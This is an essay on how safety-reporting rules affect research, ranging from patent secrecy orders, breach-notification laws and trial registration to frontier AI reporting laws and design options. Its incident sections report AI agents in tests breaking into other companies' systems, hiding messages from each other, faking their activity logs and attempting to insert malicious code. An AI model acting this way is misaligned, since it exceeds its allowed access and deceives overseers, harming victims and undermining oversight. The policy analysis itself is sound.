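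*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) found that firms that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, about fifteen years after the orders ended. Fewer of the inventions under secrecy orders reached the market, and other inventors built on them less. The policy seemed to keep the technology out of public view, as the government had intended. An earlier version, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), also found that fewer newcomers began patenting.

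Longer secrecy appears to have reduced how often later patents cited an invention. A patent application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Later patents cited the 1945 group 15% more often, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a note from an American technology policy think tank.

The end of the war is the obvious alternative explanation. Officials chose inventions for their military value, and demand for military technology collapsed in 1945, so firms had reason to leave those fields anyway. Inventions from 1945 may also have been more up to date than those from 1940, and therefore more useful to later inventors. Neither point easily explains why firms were still avoiding the fields in 1960, long after the Cold War had revived military spending.

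Secrecy orders were much more restrictive than confidential reporting on AI models would be. They barred inventors from disclosing their inventions and withheld their patents, whereas an AI company that reports to a government in confidence can still publish. The harm to research found in Gross's study is therefore closer to an upper limit on the harm from confidential reporting. But confidential reporting doesn't help outside researchers learn about a safety method that a company has already decided not to publish.

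### Data breaches: telling the regulator as well as the customer

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The laws differ, and states added provisions at different times. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used those differences to estimate how each provision affected identity theft.

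The method, called synthetic control, compares each state with a weighted mix of other states. Suppose a state began requiring reports to its regulator in 2010. The mix would include only states without that requirement, weighted so that together they resemble the state up to 2010. If the state then has 90 identity theft complaints per 100,000 people and the mix has 100, the estimated effect is a 10% fall.

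| Provision | Change in identity theft complaints |
|---|---|
| Firms must also notify a state regulator, often the attorney general | About 10% fewer |
| Firms must give notice of some breaches of encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to notify customers, or a right for customers to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Firms must give notice even when they judge the risk to be low | About 5% more |

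The encryption provision closed a loophole. Many states excused firms from giving notice if the stolen data was encrypted, and some of those laws were unclear about whether the exemption still applied if the thief had also taken the key.

Kesari thinks regulators help because they can investigate breaches and recover money for victims, which a customer notified of a breach can seldom do alone. But a state that adds a duty to notify its attorney general may also have an unusually active attorney general. If that office started prosecuting more identity thieves in the same year, the method would attribute the effects of both changes to the reporting rule. The study also counts complaints rather than thefts.

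The estimates are probably too low because one state's law can also affect other states. A national company that improves its security because of that law also protects customers elsewhere, including in the states used for comparison.

The last row is the most surprising. It could mean that customers ignore important warnings when they receive many trivial ones, much as Takáts's investigators learn little from a bank that reports everything. An exemption for low-risk breaches also gives firms a reason to protect data well, so that they qualify, and a law without the exemption removes that reason. Or the extra letters may have prompted more people to check their accounts and complain, in which case the number of thefts might not have risen.

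Earlier research mostly treated data breach disclosure laws as a single policy. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6% on average, but that figure doesn't show how the effects of different provisions varied.

By 2026, 36 states required firms to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 published the reports in a searchable form, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026). Comparing the two groups could show how much of the benefit comes from informing regulators and how much from publishing the reports.

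### Heart trials that had to name their outcome first

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Suppose the drug does nothing and the trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of seeming to show an effect by luck. There is then a 40% chance that at least one will. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can present that lucky result as the one the trial was designed to test.

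A 1997 US law led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers state a trial's purpose and main outcome, and many medical journals later refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Trial Transparency*, 2015).

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

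Several other explanations for the fall in positive results fit the evidence badly. It is harder to show a benefit over another drug than over a placebo, but about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Industry support was very common in the later trials, but we would expect it to produce more positive results. The most persuasive evidence for the effect of the reporting rules is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a secondary heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to call that the main outcome, about half the later trials might have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

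Even so, every trial in the later group was registered and none in the earlier group was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. The most likely other cause is that drug companies had fewer effective new heart drugs to test. Standard treatment had also improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so many researchers had probably planned their studies before they had to register them. Registration could still have stopped them from changing the main outcome at the end.

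If registration did cause much of the fall, it improved the research, because an accurately reported null result keeps doctors from prescribing a drug that doesn't work. AI developers have a similar freedom when they run many safety tests on a model and decide afterwards which to publish.

### Permission, liability, inventories and publicity

| Rule | Main duty | Who received the information | Measured change |
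|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Register, wait for clearance, guard and count samples | Government | Cost per paper rose 1.5 to 3.7 times more than for *Klebsiella*, partly because of funding |
| University of California safety rules | Accept inspections, train, follow stricter protocols | Mainly the university | About 3% fewer papers, possibly none |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Keep the invention secret | Government | Less follow-on invention, and firms left the affected fields |
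| Breach reports to regulators | Notify after the event | Regulator and customers, sometimes the public | About 10% fewer identity theft complaints |
| Trial registration | Name the main outcome in advance | Everyone | Positive results fell from 57% to 8% |

The studies measured different effects, so comparing them does not establish that permission requirements are burdensome and publicity requirements useful. The studies of select agent rules and secrecy orders mostly measured harm to research. The studies of breach reports and heart trials measured benefits but did not count the hours that firms or doctors spent complying. A study of whether select agent rules prevented attacks, or of how many small trials never started because of registration, might change the table considerably.

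The interviews offer better evidence that requiring permission hinders research, because they describe how it does so. Scientists complained about months without access to a laboratory, and their grants were running out while they waited. They rarely mentioned registering the laboratory. Inventories also annoyed them, but no study has separated the burden of counting samples from that of guards and background checks.

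Researchers faced personal liability in both laboratory cases, with prison terms in one and a prosecution in the other. The California chemists kept up their output, so the threat of punishment does not always reduce the amount of research, but it may well change what researchers study. The chemists who had used the most dangerous compounds became more cautious about new ones, and some pathogen researchers stopped working on select agents.

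Kesari's comparison comes closest to testing one feature at a time, because the states had broadly similar laws that differed in their details. Results were clearly better where firms also had to send the same report to a regulator with the power to act, and worse where firms had to report breaches they considered harmless. Those reports presumably took the most staff time for the least information.

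## What the first AI reporting laws have produced

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 start on 1 January 2027. It is too early for a before-and-after comparison of any of these laws. The evidence so far consists of the legal texts, a few incidents that became public in 2026, and how officials and companies responded to those incidents.

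### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's *SB 53* (2025) came first. New York's governor signed an early version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July and was the first to require outside safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

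All three apply to a frontier developer, which they define as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ |
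| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a code of practice |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
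| Regular filings by large developers | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | The same, and registration every two years | The same, yearly registration, and yearly audits from 2028 | Notice of each model over the threshold, and a report on it before release under the code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

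In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies may sign the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

A large developer in California has four main duties:

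- Publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and follow it.
- Publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report critical safety incidents.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

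For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the highest European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The state laws also fine only large developers. A start-up with little revenue that used investors' money to train a model above the threshold would have to report incidents, but these laws would not fine it for failing to do so, so s in Kaplow and Shavell's formula would be zero.

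All three states exempt incident reports and the quarterly summaries from their public records laws. California must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, but officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must explain what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

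### Universities, small firms and open models

New York is the only one of the three states to exempt universities by name. Its law does not apply to accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI, or to Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California and Illinois rely on the computing threshold to keep universities out. A university would need about 53,000 A100 chips running at full speed for ten weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, so New York's exemption hardly matters today. It will matter more as computing gets cheaper, unless lawmakers raise the threshold. California's technology department must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

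Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two research exemptions. One covers AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university that trains a model for its own experiments can rely on either, but it loses this protection if it offers the model commercially.

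The EU also places lighter duties on developers of models trained with much less computation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model that can produce text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, a threshold that a university spin-off could easily exceed. The developer must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but need not report incidents.

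The state thresholds exempt most small firms and some models that officials may want to know about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that only a few models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models fell below that threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

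None of the state laws exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, because the laws define deployment as letting others use, modify or copy a model. Researchers who adapt someone else's open model are unlikely to be covered, because in California and New York a person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. The EU exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute.

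The states require less of developers before a model's release than the EU does. No state requires notice of a training run, and a company can give an unreleased model to outside evaluators without publishing a report on it. New York and Illinois do require large developers to register before developing a frontier model there. Registrants must name their owners and contacts and pay a share of the programme's costs, but they don't have to describe their research.

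In the EU, the exemption for research before release is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify, because the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's compute before they start training it. Developers that plan to sell the model must make this estimate. A developer that trained a model only for its own use could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission.

### China: approval before launch

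China's main filing duty applies to services. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment largely concerns whether the service produces banned content. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches the service, so the duty works much like a licensing requirement. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

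The rules do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore leave researchers freer than the companies that turn their work into products, but the regulator learns little about internal models from the filings.

### The Hugging Face breach

In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block hacking. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the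 news site Mission Local, describes how the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
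2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

No deaths or injuries were reported, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so the first three do not fit. The fourth comes closer, because the agents hid what they were doing and a test of hacking ability is not obviously designed to elicit deception. But the developer must also judge that the behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that loses control of its agents while they attack another business can therefore have no duty to tell the state, because the harm was too small.

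OpenAI notified EU authorities, though it is debatable whether it had to. Article 2 of the AI Act might exempt tests of an unreleased model, but breaking into another company's live systems looks like activity in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August, so the threat of an immediate penalty can't explain the notification.

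The notification also does not show that OpenAI would have reported an escape that nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face, the victim, already knew what had happened and published its own account five days before OpenAI did. The chance of detection, in Kaplow and Shavell's terms, was therefore close to 100%, and OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent.

In August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the state's attorney general subpoenaed the company for information (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena can produce far more detail than SB 53's incident form, which asks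 for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. However, officials can send a subpoena only after they have heard about an incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Under SB 1047, a model acting without anyone's request would have been a reportable incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might therefore have been able to argue that SB 1047 did not apply either.

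### Deadlines that start at discovery

Like OpenAI's agents, some of Anthropic's Claude models acted outside a test. Anthropic reported that they had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Outside researchers have since identified more incidents that may involve OpenAI's agents. GovAI also mentions an attempt by AI agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

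Probably none of the three state laws would cover an incident in which an AI agent broke into a small firm's website during a test, nobody was hurt, and the developer noticed only two months later.

Even if the incident were reportable, a 72-hour deadline would not prevent the delay. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the deadlines in New York and Illinois start when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. A company that checks its logs every two months could therefore report an incident on the day it finds it, but up to two months after people were affected.

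### No official counts yet

None of the three states has published a count of incident reports. California's first anonymised summary is due from January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The EU AI Act sets no date for publishing a count of incidents involving general-purpose models.

Two unofficial databases track AI incidents, but they are better at finding public harms than events inside a laboratory. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains one that showed incidents rising by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The OECD database draws on news stories, so part of the increase may reflect greater press interest. The other, an open-source project called the AI Incident Database, had about 1,600 entries by July 2026.

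California's first count of reported incidents may be very low. It could be zero even if there were several serious near misses, since SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. If the count is one or two, it would be hard to keep the companies anonymous, because so few train models above the threshold.

### A voluntary accord and a federal bill

As of mid-September 2026, no federal law generally required AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella explain that other laws cover some cases. For instance, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may not have to tell anyone if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed.

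On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines concern how companies check themselves, so they could produce better information inside the companies without giving the government any of it.

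The FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty to report. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four co-sponsors from both parties on 23 July, days after the Hugging Face breach became public. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, whatever its revenue. Three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no actual harm:

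- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this.
- A developer loses control of a model.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control. Many smaller events might also qualify, and a cautious company might report every agent that leaves its test environment. That would repeat the over-reporting problem Takáts described in banking. Researchers who study containment also need to know whether an escape during a deliberate escape test counts as a loss of control.

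The bill defines what triggers a report but specifies little about what the report must contain, and it gives officials no power to demand documents. It would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 under a final one. The bill would also override the state laws' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, without replacing California's protection for whistleblowers.

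The Future Society, a nonprofit, has proposed a federal incident database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but could choose whether to report near misses (Bloomberg Government). Reporting the Hugging Face breach would most likely have been voluntary for OpenAI under this proposal.

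*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If so, developers already face something like a licensing system without published standards or deadlines, whose absence also troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

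### Reports on AI that does AI research

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says that California's quarterly summaries and the EU's code both touch on the models companies use for their own research, but neither specifies what a company should disclose about them. A company could comply by sending either a page of generalities or detailed test results.

ARI's proposal would require more. Developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and how closely people oversee it. They would report any major change within four business days, and the government would publish an annual summary. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the plan appeared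 in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies report specific details, such as how long models usually work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies could take much of this from records they already keep. Test scores would take more work, since the tests that best measure research ability need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. The paper proposes updating the scores after each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

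Confidentiality matters more for these reports than for most. If a company publicly revealed that it had moved much of its computing to automated research, its rivals might move theirs too, much as the rival in Ding's model speeds up after a public warning. The paper therefore proposes sending such details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries.

### Evaluators inside the companies

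Some companies also voluntarily let outsiders examine their systems. Anthropic worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on a report about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic shared internal documents and answered METR's written and spoken questions, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

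Such access can reveal problems that a company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic might never have reported them in a quarterly summary, because it had not found them itself.

METR also wrote an independent report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. GovAI thinks that the voluntary investigations of the breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

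ARI proposes adding a government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. A bank cannot choose its federal examiners or end their visits, whereas AI companies choose their private evaluators and agree the terms with them. These evaluators cannot order a company to fix a problem. They also don't replace a reporting regime, because their agreements with companies don't by themselves entitle officials to see more than the evaluators publish.

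### Too weak, or too many

Some critics think lawmakers left out the most useful information. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports. It wants mandatory reports to cover near misses as well. It also notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague agreement with them.

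California and New York had considered stronger versions of their laws. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill relied much more on disclosure. Late changes to that bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a duty to report code theft, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. New York dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from its final text (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

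Another critic, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome and could produce information that isn't useful. He would focus reporting on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, and he warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company could use its reports in court as evidence that it had acted responsibly. Either could be right, since a report might show that a company promptly disclosed an unforeseeable failure or that it ignored warnings.

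Separate state laws could also multiply the work. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said that federal rules would be better. From January 2027, a large developer active in all three states will normally have to file twelve summaries of internal risk a year, and a single serious incident could require reports to three states and the EU. But the laws overlap so much that the extra reports may be largely copies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Each law also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has approved one.

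Narayan suggests that New York could use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports with other states. This could spare companies some duplicate filings, but more officials would have access to the companies' secrets.

The fear that companies will become less open is based mainly on incentives. SB 53 allows fines for misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow a published framework, so a lawyer might advise a company to promise less and write more vaguely. The law tries to limit this by protecting reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies were already disclosing less about their models before SB 53 took effect, so a further decline would not by itself show that the law caused it.

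### What researchers have noticed so far

There is very little evidence of how these laws have affected researchers. No published study compares the number of papers, experiments or model releases before and after them. Nobody has surveyed the staff who prepare the reports, and the states do not publish how many hours the work takes. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed it and were still discussing basic choices, such as which companies it should cover, how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should sort incident reports.

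The laws probably have little effect on academics, who rarely come near the thresholds. They are more likely to affect company researchers, but large developers were usually writing safety frameworks and model reports before any law required them, and SB 53 lets them reuse those documents. The new work is mainly the quarterly summaries, any incident reports and, in Illinois, preparing for an audit. The only official cost estimate for a similar task comes from the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal, and it was small compared with the cost of training a model.

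## Which designs limit interference with research

For now, lawmakers who want to keep the burden on researchers low have to borrow designs from other industries. In November 2025, Wei and Heim published the first systematic comparison of incident reporting designs for AI.

### Nine industries and seven choices

Wei and Heim started with 22 industries in which a failure can do serious harm. They kept an industry if information about its reporting systems was public, researchers or officials had documented the systems well, at least two kinds of people or organisations filed reports, and the systems were not mainly for emergencies. Nine American industries met these conditions: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care.

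The study then sorted their reporting systems by seven choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone responsible for it |
| Who files and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside experts, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the danger has gone | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss, or actual harm |
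| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or action by a regulator |

Reporting systems designed for learning are usually voluntary and include near misses. Those designed to hold companies responsible are usually compulsory, cover only serious harm and send reports to a regulator. Few systems pursue both goals, so a government that wants both may need a separate system for each.

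Proposals for AI have often left these choices open. Of 30 papers on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim reviewed, 21 didn't discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, and 18 didn't discuss whether reporting would be compulsory.

The comparison cannot show which design works best. Its selection criteria favoured well-established systems, so a scheme that attracted few reports and soon closed, like Britain's for nanomaterials, would probably not have qualified. The 13 industries left out included banking and biosecurity, the source of some of the strongest complaints about useless reports and lost research. Wei and Heim also did not weigh costs against benefits. Their study is a good guide to the available options, but it does not measure how much each one hinders research.

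### Choosing who has to report

A reporting threshold protects small groups more than any other design choice, because anyone below it files nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests judging a threshold partly by when a developer can know the figure it uses, how easy that figure is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the figure | Who stays out | How a developer could avoid it |
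|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Almost all universities and small firms | Count operations narrowly, or improve the model after training |
| Yearly spending on AI research | When it sets its budget | Universities and most start-ups | Divide the work among several companies |
| Revenue | At the end of the year | Developers that sell little, however large their models | Train the model in a firm with few sales |
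| Dangerous abilities | After testing | Developers of harmless models | Test less |
| Number of users | After release | Anyone who uses a model only in-house | Delay release |

The American state laws partly close the gap in the revenue test by counting the revenue of affiliated companies too.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for a spending threshold, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because they think training compute is becoming harder to define. Developers now use models to generate training data, and it is unclear whether the operations used to do so should count. Suppose a training run uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations and generating its data used another 2 × 10²⁵. The model crosses a threshold of 10²⁶ only if both count. The company would prefer a definition that excludes data generation, and a regulator who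 suspected it of cheating would have to question the researchers who ran the training.

A spending threshold would rely on accounts that companies already keep, and the list of the biggest spenders changes more slowly than the list of the best models. The threshold would also continue to exempt universities as computing got cheaper. But officials would not hear about a dangerous model that a small company built cheaply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* opposes general company-size thresholds partly for this reason, and cites DeepSeek as a small Chinese company with an influential model. It also warns that such thresholds could cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version avoids the second problem because it counts only spending on AI.

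Lawmakers can require a model to meet more than one threshold before a law applies to it. California's vetoed SB 1047, as amended, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing alone would not have brought universities under it. A law that applied when either threshold was met would give the government more information but protect fewer researchers.

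Dangerous abilities are the most direct trigger for reporting, since they are what officials worry about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this trigger would reward developers for not testing for such abilities. A company that never tested whether its model could help make a weapon would have no result that brought it under the law.

### Where a research exemption should end

A law can exempt research by institution, purpose or scale. New York's exemption for universities is easy to apply and protects academics, but a company could move sensitive work to a campus it funds. An exemption for scientific research protects company scientists too. But nearly everything an AI developer does before releasing a model is research, so a broad exemption would hide much of what a government most wants to know. A company may also describe a public product as research, as OpenAI did in 2022 when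 it launched ChatGPT as a "research preview".

Exemptions by scale, such as the 100-gram allowance for nerve agents, apply to small experiments no matter who runs them. They work badly if a small project can do great harm. Biosecurity rules therefore cover some laboratory work whether or not anyone releases the results, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes.

The government would lose less information if the exemption ended once the work could cause harm outside the laboratory. For AI, the exemption might end when a model can act on outside computer systems, when other people can download it, or when the work enters a listed field such as pathogen design. An academic who trained a model on an isolated computer would report nothing, while a company whose test agents could reach the internet would have to report a break-in. Developers could try to avoid reporting by calling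 a poorly secured test environment isolated, so the exemption should depend on what a model could actually reach.

### Notice instead of permission

Suppose a research team needs the result of one experiment to plan the next. If each experiment requires a licence that takes 30 days, the team can run at most 12 a year. If the team only has to notify the government, it can start the next experiment the same day. The delay matters most to doctoral students and start-ups, which have limited time and money and few other projects to work on while they wait.

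In return, officials give up the chance to stop an experiment before it starts. They may also receive notices that are late or too vague to use, such as "training a language model". A short list of required facts would help: the expected compute, the start date, the purpose and the name of someone who can answer questions. Requiring facts is also legally safer in the United States. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose facts that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" than one that asks for subjective judgments. A question about the chance of a catastrophe would take a scientist longer to answer and be harder to defend in court.

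A government could still keep licences for a short, specific list of the most dangerous experiments, much as Anderljung and colleagues propose.

### A short report first

After a serious incident, the people who understand it best are usually busy containing it. Wei and Heim suggest that a company send a brief report soon after discovery and add the details and causes later. The EU AI Act already allows this for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The first report lets officials decide whether to act, and researchers don't have to guess at the causes before they've had time to investigate.

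Officials have to accept that early reports will be incomplete and sometimes wrong. If the law punishes honest mistakes in them, lawyers will want to check every line, which will delay the reports. The full report needs its own deadline, because a company could otherwise file a vague early report and never follow up.

The amount of detail required can also depend on the harm. A minor incident might need only a form, while a death would require test records and an explanation of what failed. This saves the most time for companies that have many small incidents, but it also gives them a reason to describe a serious one as minor.

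### One office for several agencies

American companies face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies. Wei and Heim note that some of these duplicate each other. By contrast, the US Coast Guard runs a single centre that takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency.

A similar office for AI would help large developers most, because they have to report to several governments, but it would also help start-ups that don't know which agency to call. Specialist agencies might lose some of the questions on their own forms, or they might all insist on adding their questions to the shared form, making it longer than the forms it replaced. A central store of secrets would also attract spies, so the office should send each agency only the parts it needs.

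### Recipients that do not punish, and reports that stay secret

In the aviation system, people report a great deal to an agency that cannot fine them. Another model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate a crash but cannot regulate airlines, and which lets companies take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim report that companies cooperate partly to get the information. They add that a regulator may not want many reports, because a long list of incidents can make its supervision look poor.

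Sending reports to a body without enforcement powers mainly protects the engineers and companies involved in a mistake, but a regulator that never sees the reports cannot use them to stop a repeat offender. A company might also report its own deliberate misconduct to escape punishment. Reporting systems usually prevent this, as in aviation, by excluding crimes and deliberate violations from protection.

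Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete intensely, and almost none of their employees belong to unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes. Close cooperation could also make an agency too friendly to the companies it deals with.

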